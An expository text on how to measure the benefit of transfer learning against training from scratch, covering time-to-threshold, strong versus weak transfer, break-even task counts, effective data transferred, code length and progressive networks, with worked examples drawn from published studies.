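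Each row is a separate run. He and colleagues cut the learning rate tenfold twice near the end of every run, and accuracy jumped each time. Accuracy midway through a 540,000-step run would therefore be lower than the same network could reach in a run planned to end at that step. To find out how training length affects the comparison, an experimenter has to train a new network for each length.

How much extra training a scratch network needs also depends on the target task. When the detector had to locate points on the human body, such as elbows and knees, the scratch network matched the pretrained one (65.6 against 65.5) after only 180,000 steps. He and colleagues suggest that ImageNet labels teach a network little about exactly where things are.

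They then cut the target set to 10,000 photographs, less than a tenth of COCO. They tuned the settings for the pretrained network and used the same ones for the scratch network. The pretrained network peaked at 26.0 after 60,000 steps, and the scratch network reached 25.9 after 220,000. With 1,000 photographs, the pretrained network scored 9.9 and the scratch network 3.5, or 5.4 after they tuned its settings separately. The scratch network learned to fit its 1,000 training photographs as well as the pretrained one did, though more slowly, so it needed more examples, and extra steps could not have closed the gap.

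Kaiming He and colleagues estimate that training from scratch catches up after roughly as much computation as pretraining and fine-tuning take together. The two totals are close when counted in pixels, but not in images. Pretraining typically goes through ImageNet's 1.28 million images 100 times, and 180,000 steps of fine-tuning go through COCO about 24 times, for a total of 131 million images. Training from scratch for 540,000 steps uses only 8.5 million images. But each COCO image has about 21 times as many pixels, so pretraining and fine-tuning process 9.4 trillion pixels and training from scratch processes 9.1 trillion.

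In *Benchmarking Detection Transfer Learning with Vision Transformers*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2021) searched for a learning rate and two other settings separately for each starting point, using longer trial runs for random weights. They then trained the pretrained networks for 25, 50 or 100 passes through COCO and those starting from random weights for 100, 200 or 400, and kept the best result for each starting point.

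| Starting weights | Smaller network (ViT-B) | Larger network (ViT-L) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 48.9 | 50.7 |
| ImageNet with labels | 47.9 | 49.3 |
| MoCo v3, ImageNet without labels | 47.9 | 49.3 |
| BEiT, ImageNet without labels | 49.8 | 53.3 |
| MAE, ImageNet without labels | 50.3 | 53.3 |

All four kinds of pretraining made learning about four times faster, yet two of them ended below training from scratch. A time to threshold set at 45 would show positive transfer for every pretrained network, while final scores would show negative transfer for half of them. BEiT and MAE, which learn by filling in hidden parts of images, ended above scratch, and their lead was larger for the larger network. (BEiT also relied on a component trained on about 250 million other images.)

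Most of these networks were beginning to overfit by the end of the longest runs, so more training made them worse on new images. This is good evidence that extra steps alone would not have changed their ranking, although Li and colleagues note that stronger regularization might have made even longer training worthwhile. Earlier work by He and colleagues showed that a network trained from scratch can catch up with one pretrained on ImageNet labels, but Li and colleagues' results suggest that this doesn't hold for every kind of pretraining.

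### Longer runs in recent work

In several recent comparisons, the network trained from scratch still did worse after extra training. *Do Newer Lightweight CNNs Perform Better Under Resource Constraints?* (2026) trained EfficientNet-B0, a small image classifier, for 20 passes over the training data starting from ImageNet weights, and for 20 and 100 passes in separate runs starting from random weights.

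| Target dataset | Pretrained lead, scratch at 20 passes | Pretrained lead, scratch at 100 passes | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.38 points | 3.29 points | 39% |
| CIFAR-100 | 14.90 points | 10.10 points | 32% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 20.65 points | 17.54 points | 15% |

The longer runs took about five times as long (160 minutes instead of 32 on CIFAR-10). That wasn't enough for the scratch network to close the gap, but with only two points per dataset, it's unclear whether the network had levelled off. The Tiny ImageNet gap is also a special case, because that dataset is a subset of ImageNet.

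*Falcon Perception* (2026) compared random weights with weights trained to imitate several existing vision models as starting points for a 300-million-parameter model that finds objects in images. After 230,000 steps, the randomly initialised model was still well behind. When the task was outlining objects instead of drawing boxes around them, training from random weights broke down early. This is an optimisation failure that more steps with the same training setup would not fix.

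Reporting results at a fixed training budget can also be a mistake. *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale* (2026) measures the effect of pretraining on early optimisation separately from its effect on final performance, and repeats the comparison with 2% to 100% of the target data.

### Zero percent after 5,000 steps

The largest gap comes from Chandok and Park's *A Systematic Study of Behavioral Cloning for Scientific Data Annotation* (2026). They trained a model to operate annotation software by imitating recorded clicks from nine simulated tasks, such as tracking neurons from frame to frame. In the new target task, the screen showed 12 objects, and the model had to click every one that matched a template, usually two to five of them. A trial counted as a success only if the model clicked them all.

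Fine-tuning for 1,000 steps on 500 example sequences gave 76.6% success, and 5,000 steps on 7,800 sequences gave 77.7%. The same architecture trained from random weights on the 7,800 sequences scored 0% after both 1,000 and 5,000 steps, under two learning-rate settings. Chandok and Park conclude that longer training on the target task cannot make up for the missing pretraining.

Five thousand steps are too few to support that conclusion. The nine-task source training took 100,000 steps, and a model trained on just one of the nine tasks ran for 109,355. Chandok and Park also fine-tuned the nine-task model to trace nerve fibres in images of human brain tissue. It scored 41.9% after 5,000 steps and 92.5% after 95,000. If a pretrained model can need that many steps, a model with random weights might too. The matching task is simpler than tracing nerve fibres, but a model trained from scratch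 also has to learn how to use the software.

A score of zero is weak evidence about whether the model was learning. A model that got each click right half the time would complete a trial with four targets only about 6% of the time, so the success rate could stay near zero while the model's clicking improved. In the single-task run, the ability to place markers precisely appeared suddenly, after the training error had fallen a long way. In one of the two settings trained from scratch, the learning rate was warming up for the first 2,000 of the 5,000 steps.

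However, a scratch model that has learned nothing usable after 5,000 steps may be stuck, since at the batch size used for source training those steps go through 7,800 short sequences about 20 times. Chandok and Park suspect that having to choose among many objects dilutes the learning signal. The scratch model's error on its own training examples would be the most helpful measurement. If that error had fallen as low as the fine-tuned model's while success on new trials stayed at 0%, the model would lack data, as with He and colleagues' 1,000 photographs. If the error was still falling, the effect of longer training is unknown. A 100,000-step scratch run would have been feasible, since the main nine-task run took about two days on four graphics processors.

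The scratch baseline may also have lacked more than the pretraining on nine tasks. The nine-task model's image encoder, DINOv2, was already pretrained on photographs. If the scratch model's encoder started from random weights, as the description suggests, the 0% reflects the loss of both stages of pretraining. A control with the pretrained encoder and random weights everywhere else would show what the annotation tasks added. The experiment does show that, within 5,000 steps and with 7,800 sequences, fine-tuning works and these two scratch recipes do not.

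### Whether to count the source task

All these comparisons measure training time from the start of target training. Taylor and Stone call this the target task time scenario and contrast it with a total time scenario, which also counts the time spent learning the source task. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Narvekar, Peng and colleagues, 2020) calls the first setting weak transfer and the second strong transfer.

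Whether to count the source training time depends on why that training took place. If a model was already trained for another job, leaving out its training time is reasonable. If an engineer trains a robot on an easy task only to prepare it for a hard one, the time spent on the easy task is part of the total. Taylor and Stone found that most of the methods they surveyed relied on a human to pick the source task, yet left out the source training time.

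One way to measure strong transfer is to shift the transfer curve right by the length of the source training. In the drawer example, the transfer robot had a forward transfer score of +.25 over five steps and reached a success rate of .6 one step sooner than the scratch robot. If the source task had taken two steps, the transfer robot would reach .6 at step 4, one step later than the scratch robot. If it also scored zero on the drawer until step 2, its average over the five steps would fall from .59 to .315, against .45 from scratch, and its forward transfer score would become −.25.

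Narvekar and colleagues mention that the experimenter can pause source training at intervals and test the current policy on the target task, instead of counting the source period as zero. This credits the agent with any target skill it gains during source training.

*Small LLMs* (2026) applies something close to the strong test to language models. It compares training a small model from scratch with training a larger model, pruning away part of it and continuing to train what remains. The study first trained the scratch models on as many tokens (pieces of words) as the pruned model's final stage. Because that leaves out the large model's training, it also trained them on as many tokens as the whole pipeline used. With the larger number, scratch training beat pruning of whole layers on every benchmark, by 0.6 to 4.0%, but lost to pruning of individual weights on six of eight accuracy benchmarks.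 Even with equal token counts, the pruned models took more computation to train, because each token takes more computation in the larger model.

### The break-even number of target tasks

A source task that costs too much for one target task can pay off over several. Let $S$ be the cost of source training, $C$ the cost of learning one target task from scratch, and $F$ the cost of learning it by fine-tuning. With $N$ similar target tasks, training each from scratch costs $NC$, while reuse costs $S + NF$. The two are equal when

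$$S + NF = NC \quad\Longrightarrow\quad N = \frac{S}{C - F}$$

If source training takes 100 hours, training from scratch takes 30 and fine-tuning takes 10, then fine-tuning saves 20 hours per target task and breaks even after 100/20 = 5 target tasks.

| Target tasks | Hours from scratch | Hours with reuse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 110 |
| 3 | 90 | 130 |
| 5 | 150 | 150 |
| 10 | 300 | 200 |

The speed-up measured by weak transfer would be threefold in every row. When target tasks differ in size, reuse reduces total training once the savings on the individual tasks add up to more than $S$. If $F$ is as large as $C$, reuse never reduces the total.

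The break-even number is sensitive to the quality of the scratch baseline, because the formula uses only the difference between $C$ and $F$. If better settings cut scratch training from 30 hours to 20, the break-even number doubles to 10, and if they cut it to 12 hours, the number rises to 50. The time spent searching for good settings and trying source tasks that turned out to be useless should also be counted.

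$C$ and $F$ must measure the training needed to reach the same performance. In He and colleagues' experiment, the pretrained ResNet-50 scored 40.3 after 180,000 steps, and the network trained from scratch passed that score in the 360,000-step run. The scratch run processed about 3.0 trillion more pixels, and ImageNet pretraining processed 6.4 trillion, so pretraining breaks even on the third detector (6.4 / 3.0 ≈ 2.1). Counted in images, it breaks even at 45 detectors. Pixels are probably the better measure, since computation in these networks grows with image size. The ImageNet weights were also free to download, so $S$ was close to zero for most people building a detector.

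For Chandok and Park's matching task, $C$ is unknown because the scratch model never succeeded, but it is more than 5,000 steps. $S$ is 100,000 steps and $F$ is about 1,000. If every step counts equally, reusing the source training saves more steps than it took after at most 25 such tasks. If scratch training would have worked after 50,000 steps, three tasks are enough.

The developer also chooses how large $S$ is. Li and colleagues varied the length of MAE pretraining and found that detection scores rose substantially between 100 and 800 passes through ImageNet. Doubling the length from 800 to 1,600 passes raised the score only from 53.1 to 53.3, so the extra passes would be hard to justify for a single detector.

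The returns do not always diminish so smoothly. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) fine-tuned a language model, Pythia-1.4B, on a reasoning task whose stages require looking progressively further ahead. It started from checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different points in pretraining) and gave each the same fine-tuning budget of 500,000 PFLOPs, where one PFLOP is 10^15 arithmetic operations.

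| Pretraining steps | Pretraining tokens | Approximate pretraining cost | Highest stage completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.1 billion | 18,000 PFLOPs | 27 |
| 10,000 | 21 billion | 180,000 PFLOPs | 27 |
| 100,000 | 210 billion | 1,800,000 PFLOPs | 57 |

The third column estimates computation using a common rule of thumb, six operations per weight per token. The first 1,000 pretraining steps used computation equal to less than 4% of the fine-tuning budget, and the resulting model completed stage 8 with about an eighth of the computation that a model starting from random weights used. The next 9,000 steps didn't take the model to a higher stage. The longest pretraining run did, but it used about 3.5 times the fine-tuning budget. A strong-transfer comparison with that run would have to give the model trained from scratch about 2.3 million PFLOPs.

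### When a multilingual checkpoint stops paying

In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) looked for the training budget at which the better choice switches between fine-tuning a multilingual model and training from scratch. They trained language models for one trillion tokens each on text in 420 languages, then continued training on one language at a time. They also trained models of the same size from scratch on that language alone. They measured error on unseen text in the target language.

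Fine-tuning was ahead at first for all eight languages that Longpre and colleagues plotted. For models with 2 billion weights, training from scratch overtook it after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. They leave the reason for the crossover to future work.

Larger models cross over later. Longpre and colleagues fitted the computation at the crossover, $C^*$, to the number of weights, $W$. By the same six-operations rule of thumb, the fit also gives the crossover in tokens, $D^*$:

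$$C^* = k\,W^{1.65}, \qquad D^* = \frac{C^*}{6W} = \frac{k}{6}\,W^{0.65}$$

The paper prints two values of $k$. The value in the main text, 1,113,708, gives 206 billion tokens for a 2-billion-weight model, which falls inside the observed range. The value in a figure caption, 10,283,128, gives 1.9 trillion tokens and is probably a mistake.

The results in *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) fit this rule less well. A model with 1.1 billion weights, trained from scratch on 120 billion tokens of Portuguese, scored 11.7 on a combined benchmark. A model of the same architecture that started from TinyLlama, pretrained mainly on English, scored 27.1 with about half as much Portuguese text. The formula puts the crossover for this size at about 140 billion tokens, so the gap should have been small at 120 billion. However, the two studies measure different things, and a model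 can predict text about as well as another and still do much worse on benchmark questions.

The starting checkpoint differs too. Longpre and Ebrahimi (2026), in a shorter account also called *ATLAS*, say that the exact thresholds depend on the base model and its mix of languages. In the original experiments, English made up 5% of the multilingual training text and each of the other plotted languages 1.4%. The checkpoint had therefore already trained on about 14 billion tokens of a target language such as French, so its source training included some target training. If a language had less text than the crossover requires, the scratch model would also have to train on the same text repeatedly, and the fitted rule doesn't account for the smaller benefit of repetition.

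The crossover comes from a weak-transfer comparison, which leaves out the trillion tokens used to train the checkpoint. Fine-tuning saves tokens only at error levels that the scratch model reaches before the crossover, so the saving per language must be smaller than the crossover. If every language crossed over at 283 billion tokens, the checkpoint would have to be fine-tuned for at least four languages (1,000/283, rounded up) to save as many tokens as its training used. At 144 billion, it would need at least seven. A developer who wants only a French model, and has enough French text, would use fewer tokens by training from scratch, unless someone else has already trained the checkpoint.

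## How much target data reuse saves

The crossover points that Longpre and colleagues found measure the amount of target data as well as the amount of training, since every token is new data until the text runs out. An experimenter can compare two models' learning curves over target examples vertically, by their performance at a fixed number of examples, or horizontally, by how many more examples the scratch model needs to reach a fixed performance. *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale* makes the vertical comparison at six data budgets, subtracting the scratch models' average score from the fine-tuned models' average.

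In Birchfield's cat-and-truck example, fine-tuning reached 76.7% accuracy with 30 images. If a network trained from scratch needed 300 images to match that accuracy, pretraining would have saved 270 images. This comparison measures time to threshold in examples, with the fine-tuned model's score as the threshold. The 13-point accuracy gap at 30 images doesn't determine the saving, because gaining 13 points can take ten images where the from-scratch learning curve is steep and 10,000 where it is nearly flat.

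### Effective data transferred

*Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) turned the horizontal reading into a formula. The researchers trained language models to predict Python code, starting from random weights, from pretraining on ordinary text (24 billion characters of web pages, Wikipedia and books), or from pretraining on an equal mix of text and code in other programming languages. They varied model size and the amount of Python over four orders of magnitude each, and stopped each run when its performance on unseen code was best.

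Suppose a pretrained model trains on $D_F$ characters of Python. A scratch model of the same size would need a larger amount, $D_E$, to reach the same error. The difference is the *effective data transferred*, $D_T = D_E - D_F$. With $N$ for the number of weights, Hernandez and colleagues found that

$$D_T = k\,D_F^{\alpha}\,N^{\beta}$$

For pretraining on text, $k$ is 19,000, $\alpha$ is .18 and $\beta$ is .38. For the mix of text and code, $k$ is 210,000, $\alpha$ is .096 and $\beta$ is again .38. The formula applies only when target data are scarce, defined as at most a tenth of what the model would need to get within 1% of its best possible performance.

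Take a model with 40 million weights that has trained on text and now fine-tunes on 300,000 characters of Python:

$$D_T = 19{,}000 \times 300{,}000^{.18} \times 40{,}000{,}000^{.38} \approx 19{,}000 \times 9.68 \times 774 \approx 142 \text{ million}$$

According to the fitted formula, pretraining helped as much as 142 million characters of Python would have, about 475 times as many as the model was fine-tuned on. In the individual runs for this case, the ratio was nearer 1,000, so the formula can be off by a factor of two at a single point. The pretraining text was 24 billion characters long, so roughly 170 characters of ordinary text helped as much as one character of Python.

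| Python characters for fine-tuning | Worth of text pretraining | Ratio | Worth of text-and-code pretraining | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 142 million | 475 | 546 million | 1,818 |
| 3 million | 215 million | 72 | 680 million | 227 |
| 30 million | 326 million | 11 | 849 million | 28 |

(The last row assumes that 30 million characters still counts as scarce for a model of this size.)

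Because $\alpha$ is small, ten times as much Python raises the effective data transferred by only 50%, so the ratio drops steeply. Making the model ten times larger multiplies the effective data transferred by 2.4. Hernandez and colleagues treat $\alpha$ as a measure of how close the source is to the target, with smaller values meaning closer.

The pretraining text might have contained some Python, which would make this partly ordinary training on the target. Before any fine-tuning, the larger models already did about as well as models trained from scratch on an amount of Python equal to 0.3% of the text, so Hernandez and colleagues mixed that much extra Python into the text. If Python already in the text had been responsible, the effective data should have doubled. It rose 4.5-fold, so most of the benefit seems to have come from the rest of the text.

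The estimates have other weaknesses. The training settings came from models trained from scratch on text, and on the smallest datasets training ended before the learning rate had finished warming up. The estimates also become unreliable when data are plentiful, because the learning curves for training from scratch flatten and a tiny difference in error then corresponds to a huge difference in data. With models of about a million weights and more than 100 million characters of Python, training from scratch did better than fine-tuning, so the effective data transferred was negative.

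### What later work has changed

The formula has no term for the amount of source data. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) accounts for it with a *transfer gap*, which determines how efficient fine-tuning would be with unlimited pretraining data. *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning* (2025) predicts the target error directly from the model size and the amounts of pretraining and fine-tuning data. On several image datasets, pretraining data mattered most and fine-tuning data had a fairly modest effect.

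*Understanding multi-fidelity training of machine-learned force-fields* (2025) gives a practical example of this trade-off. Its models predict molecular energies and forces. The source labels come from density functional theory, and the target labels come from coupled-cluster calculations, which are more accurate but take much more computation. Pretraining on 45,000 source labels and fine-tuning on 1,000 target labels gave a better model than pretraining on 10,000 and fine-tuning on 100,000, with a hundredth as many target labels and fewer than half as many labels in total.

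Hernandez and colleagues tested only transformers, and the exponents may differ for other architectures and kinds of pretraining. In *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?*, Li, Bonassi and colleagues (2026) pretrained more than 120 models on recordings of the heart's electrical activity, froze them, and trained a new output layer for each of eleven target datasets. They fitted power laws to error rather than to effective data. The exponent for model size was 1.3 to 2.5 times as large for ResNets as for transformers. The exponent for the amount of pretraining data was up to 16 times as large for models pretrained without diagnostic labels as for models pretrained with them.

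The comparison can now be with a method other than training from scratch. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) trains a reference method on different amounts of target data and uses its curve to convert any other method's error into effective data. It reports only conversions that fall between measured points, which avoids unreliable estimates from extending the curve.

### Robot demonstrations

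Robot demonstrations are expensive because a person usually has to steer the machine through each one. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, the TRI LBM Team (2025) at the Toyota Research Institute measured how many demonstrations pretraining saves. A large behavior model is a single policy trained on demonstrations of many tasks. The team trained one on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, fine-tuned it on one task at a time, and compared it with a policy of the same architecture trained on that task alone.

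The trials were unusually careful. The people running the real robots didn't know which policy they were testing. For each starting arrangement of objects, they ran every policy once, in random order, so that a change in lighting would affect them all alike. An overlay on the camera image helped them put the objects back in the same places. Each policy had 50 attempts per real task and condition and 200 per simulated one, totaling 1,800 real attempts and more than 47,000 simulated ones.

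Many tasks were too hard for any policy to finish often, so the team recorded both success and *task completion*, the share of a task's milestones that the robot reached. A separate group rechecked about 27% of the real attempts and found that success had been recorded incorrectly in 2.3% of those.

The team compared success rates with a sequential test, which goes through the paired attempts one at a time and stops once the evidence is strong enough, while keeping the false alarm rate below 5%. They compared average task completion with Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different variances. When they compared several policies on a task, they applied the Bonferroni correction to the pairs of policies, but they did not correct across tasks.

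On five long simulated tasks that were absent from pretraining, the fine-tuned policy matched the single-task policy with less than 30% of the demonstrations. On a real task, setting a breakfast table, fine-tuning on 15% of the demonstrations beat training from scratch on all of them. That is a more than sixfold saving in demonstrations, but the comparison is based on milestones reached, since the single-task policy never set the whole table. Overall, the team estimates a three- to fivefold saving.

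The scratch policies trained for more steps than the fine-tuned ones (100,000 against 30,000 on real tasks, and 25,000 against 10,000 in simulation), so too little training is unlikely to explain the saving. But both used the same learning rate, which may have suited the pretrained weights better. The architecture also includes an image encoder from CLIP, so the scratch policies probably weren't trained entirely from scratch, and the saving measures what robot pretraining added. The reported uncertainty accounts for the limited number of attempts but not for variation between training runs. After the trials, the team found an error in how the pretraining data was scaled, which seems more likely to have reduced the saving than inflated it.

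*RoboCasa365* (2026) found a similar figure in simulation. Across 50 target tasks, policies without pretraining needed roughly three times as many demonstrations to match pretrained ones.

Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, tested a wider range of dataset sizes on a cheap real arm that had to put a green ball in a basket and ignore two red ones. The table compares ACT, a policy trained from scratch except for its ImageNet image encoder, with π0.5, a model pretrained on data from many robots, of which Cowling fine-tuned only the part that generates actions. The last two columns use linear interpolation between ACT's results to estimate the dataset size at which ACT matches π0.5.

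| Demonstrations | ACT successes | π0.5 successes | Demonstrations ACT needs to match π0.5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 of 40 | 16 of 40 | 43 | 3.6 |
| 25 | 11 of 40 | 28 of 40 | 76 | 3.1 |
| 50 | 18 of 40 | 27 of 40 | 74 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 37 of 40 | 30 of 40 | 82 | 0.8 |
| 200 | 35 of 40 | 29 of 40 | 79 | 0.4 |

With 12 or 25 demonstrations, the pretrained model saves about as much data as in the other two robot studies. By 100 demonstrations, pretraining no longer helps measurably. ACT does better at 100 and 200 demonstrations, but the difference could be due to chance (*p* = .07 and .16, respectively).

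Even that may depend on the training length, which Cowling kept the same for every dataset size. With 200 demonstrations of about 514 frames each, π0.5 saw each frame about twice during training and ACT about eight times. With 12 demonstrations, π0.5 saw each frame about 31 times. π0.5's success rate may have levelled off because it was undertrained on the larger sets, but Cowling says the study can't show whether this was the reason.

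The two policies also have different architectures, so the comparison helps someone choose a policy but doesn't isolate the effect of the source task. Cowling scored the attempts knowing which policy was running, and tested them on different days in different light. The fine-tuning recipe mattered more than any of these factors. When Cowling used LoRA with the same steps and learning rate, π0.5 succeeded in only 4 of 110 attempts across all dataset sizes.

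### Code length

A horizontal reading works only if the scratch curve eventually catches up with the fine-tuned one. *LightPFP* (2025), another study of models that predict forces between atoms, found that the fine-tuned models were better at every dataset size and that the scratch curve was beginning to flatten, so it was hard to quantify how much extra data would have closed the gap.

Code length avoids this problem by summing a model's prediction errors as the target examples arrive. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) applied it to deep networks, and *Learning and Evaluating General Linguistic Intelligence* (Yogatama et al., 2019) used it to measure how quickly language models learn a new task.

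The idea comes from sending messages. Alice has a list of questions with their answers, Bob has only the questions, and Alice wants to send him the answers in as few bits as possible. She sends the first block of answers without any compression. Both of them then train identical models on that block, with the same random seed, and Alice uses the model's predictions to compress the second block. An answer to which the model gave probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, so good predictions are cheap to send. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the answers. With $n_1$ examples in the first block and $K$ possible answers, the total over $M$ blocks is

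$$L = n_1 \log_2 K \;-\; \sum_{i=2}^{M}\;\sum_{j \in \text{block } i} \log_2 p_{i-1}(y_j \mid x_j)$$

where $p_{i-1}(y_j \mid x_j)$ is the probability that the model trained on the earlier blocks gives to the correct answer $y_j$ for question $x_j$.

In an invented yes-or-no task with 800 examples, suppose that each model gives the same probability to every correct answer within a block.

| Block | Examples | Scratch probability | Scratch bits | Fine-tuned probability | Fine-tuned bits |
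|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | .50 | 100.0 | .50 | 100.0 |
| 2 | 100 | .60 | 73.7 | .80 | 32.2 |
| 3 | 200 | .80 | 64.4 | .85 | 46.9 |
| 4 | 400 | .90 | 60.8 | .90 | 60.8 |
| Total | 800 | | 298.9 | | 239.9 |

Both models end at .90, so their final scores would show no transfer, but the fine-tuned model saves 59 bits along the way. Both Yogatama and colleagues and *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) point out that the sum is closely related to the area under a learning curve over examples. The sum needs no threshold and can be computed even if the scratch model never catches up.

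Yogatama and colleagues split SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, into eight blocks of about 10,000 examples. They took the settings for each block from the model that did best on the previous block, to avoid tuning on the examples they were about to score. They compared models pretrained only on unlabelled text with the same models after further training on other labelled tasks, including other question-answering sets. F1 measures how well a predicted answer overlaps the correct one.

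| Model | Final F1 | Code length (thousands of bits) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, text only | 86.5 | 102.4 |
| BERT, text and labelled tasks | 87.1 | 31.7 |
| ELMo, text only | 81.8 | 113.0 |
| ELMo, text and labelled tasks | 82.3 | 54.5 |

Training on the labelled tasks first barely changed the final scores, but it cut BERT's code length by more than two-thirds. Much of that reduction came from the first block. The text-only models had a random output layer, so Yogatama and colleagues used the uncompressed code length for all 10,000 answers in that block. The other models had an output layer trained on question answering, and BERT reached an F1 of 62.9 before it saw any SQuAD examples. The shorter code therefore reflects a jumpstart at least as much as faster learning, and a smaller first block would probably have narrowed the gap.

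In the invented example, a fine-tuned model that gave the correct answers in the first block a probability of .70 would save another 48.5 bits without learning any faster afterwards. A model that starts badly may have a longer total code length than another model even if its final predictions are better. Code length also doesn't measure model size or the amount of computation, and it requires a model that outputs probabilities.

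### Why the saving shrinks

The saving from transfer usually shrinks as target data grow, as Atanov and colleagues found with images. In the force-field study, pretraining cut the error by 85% with 1,000 accurate labels and by 50% with 100,000. *PRECOCIAL* (2026) pretrained very small language models on synthetic data and fine-tuned them on Wikipedia text. With 2,000 documents, the smallest amount, the pretrained model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was .41 lower than that of a model without pretraining. With more documents, the difference was smaller and no longer statistically significant, though a small difference would be hard to detect with only three seeds.

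Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025) derive this pattern mathematically in *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks*. They study networks with so many neurons per layer that random differences between neurons average out, so equations can predict the network's behavior. In the simplest case, the network is linear, its inputs are lists of $D$ independent random numbers, and each task's correct answer depends on one direction in the input space. The network learns the source task, then its features are frozen and a new output layer learns the target task. Lauditi and colleagues call this fine-tuning, but other studies call it head-only training.

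Three quantities set the gain:

- $\alpha$ is the alignment of the source and target directions, from 0 for unrelated tasks to 1 for identical ones.
- $\nu$ is the number of target examples divided by $D$, here between 0 and 1.
- $\chi$ is how far source training stretched the network's features along the source direction. It grows with the strength of feature learning, and it is zero if training leaves the features as they were.

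From scratch, the expected error is $1-\nu$. With unlimited source data, their formula for the error after transfer rearranges to

$$(1-\nu)\left[\,1-\alpha^2+\frac{\alpha^2}{(1+\chi\nu)^2}\right]$$

The bracket is never above 1, so transfer can't hurt in this case. Only the square of $\alpha$ appears, so a source direction that points opposite to the target helps as much as one that points the same way, since the new output layer can flip the sign. For $\alpha = .8$ and $\chi = 4$, the formula gives these errors. Setting the scratch error equal to each one gives the amount of data that training from scratch would need to match it.

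| Target examples ÷ $D$ | Error from scratch | Error with transfer | Scratch examples ÷ $D$ for the same error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .10 | .90 | .62 | .38 | 3.8 |
| .25 | .75 | .39 | .61 | 2.4 |
| .50 | .50 | .22 | .78 | 1.6 |
| .90 | .10 | .04 | .96 | 1.07 |

With very few target examples, the ratio approaches $1 + 2\alpha^2\chi$, or 6.1 here. It falls towards 1 as target examples are added, because the source task gives the network information about only one direction. Target examples give it information about every direction, including that one, and nearly $D$ of them are enough to determine the answer without the source task. In this model, the vertical gap instead widens from .28 to .36 between the first two rows, then closes.

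Transfer can hurt when source data are limited, because the network also stretches its features along a random direction that reflects chance variation in the source sample. If the target happens to depend slightly on that direction, transfer still helps when the tasks are similar and target examples are few, but training from scratch does better once there are enough target examples.

Extremely strong feature learning can also cause negative transfer. The features collapse onto a single direction, which is all the output layer can use. Even with plentiful source data, the error then stays at $1-\alpha^2$ however many target examples are used. For $\alpha = .8$ the error is .36, so training from scratch does better once $\nu$ exceeds .64. With half as many source examples as input dimensions, and the random direction unrelated to the target, the error is .68 and training from scratch does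 better once $\nu$ exceeds .32.

These formulas assume a linear network, random inputs with no structure, noiseless linear tasks, frozen features and training in infinitely small steps. Real images and text break most of these assumptions, so the numbers aren't reliable predictions of the saving on a real dataset. When source data is limited, Lauditi and colleagues also leave the strengths of the useful and accidental directions as unsolved constants, and their curves rely on a guess about how those constants behave.

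They tested the general pattern on a nonlinear network with one hidden layer, which learned to tell airplanes from automobiles and then, with its features frozen, airplanes from trucks. Stronger feature learning on the source task lowered the error when target images were few, but this difference disappeared as the number of target images grew. In a second experiment, the features could keep changing on the target task. After training on 10,000 source images from two classes, the network learned two different classes from 200 images with a lower error than a network trained from scratch, at every strength of feature learning they tried.

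Alignment alone did not guarantee a gain in these nonlinear networks. A network that had first learned a straight-line function learned the square of that function faster than one trained from scratch. But a network that had first learned a fifth-degree polynomial got no benefit when learning a second-degree polynomial, even though the two functions' directions had an alignment of .8. Lauditi and colleagues attribute this to features that the harder source task required but the simpler target task did not.

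## Fine-tuning against reuse of selected parts

In the experiments by Lauditi and colleagues, the network that had learned a fifth-degree polynomial began its simpler target task with features it didn't need. Fine-tuning can deal with such features only by changing them. It copies the source weights into the new model once, before training, and target training can then overwrite any of them. It can't protect useful features or restore ones it has damaged. After long training, a fine-tuned network may still contain nearly everything it learned on the source task or almost nothing, and the learning curve could look the same either way.

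Reusing source structure keeps the old features available throughout target training, so the new parts can use them early, late or not at all. Reuse usually makes the model bigger, and a bigger model may learn faster for reasons unrelated to the source task.

### Progressive networks, column by column

Rusu and colleagues gave each task a network of its own, called a column, and connected the columns. The procedure has four steps:

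1. Train column 1 on the source task and freeze its weights.
2. Add column 2, with random weights, for the target task.
3. Connect each layer of column 2 to the layer below it in both columns. The connections that come from column 1 are called lateral.
4. Train column 2 and the lateral connections on the target task.

A third task gets a third column, with lateral connections from the other two. The activations of layer *i* in column *k* are

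$$h_{k,i} = f\Big(W_{k,i}\,h_{k,i-1} + \sum_{j=1}^{k-1} U_{k,j,i}\,h_{j,i-1}\Big)$$

where $W$ holds the weights within the column, $U$ holds the lateral weights from an earlier column *j*, and $f$ replaces negative numbers with zero.

Suppose a unit in column 2 receives a signal of 2 from its own column, with weight .5, and a signal of 3 from column 1, with weight .4. Its output is 1 + 1.2 = 2.2. If training moves the lateral weight to 0, the output is 1 and column 1 has no effect on the unit. If training moves it to −.4, the signal from column 1 makes the sum negative and switches the unit off. Column 2 can therefore use what column 1 learned, counteract it or leave it out. Nothing flows back into column 1, so performance on the source task can't get worse.

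The lateral signals first pass through an adapter. It multiplies them by a learned number, because signals from different columns may differ in scale, and then compresses them through a small hidden layer.

The cost rises quickly with the number of tasks. Between two layers of *n* units, column *k* needs $n^2$ weights of its own and, without adapters, another $n^2$ for each earlier column. For *K* columns the total is

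$$n^2\,\frac{K(K+1)}{2}$$

Two columns need three times as many weights as one, four need ten times as many, and ten need 55 times as many. Adapters don't remove the quadratic growth, because their compressing layer takes input from every earlier column and so widens with each new column. Rusu and colleagues found that later columns used a shrinking share of their capacity, which suggests that pruning could limit the growth. The user also has to specify the task so that the network uses the right column.

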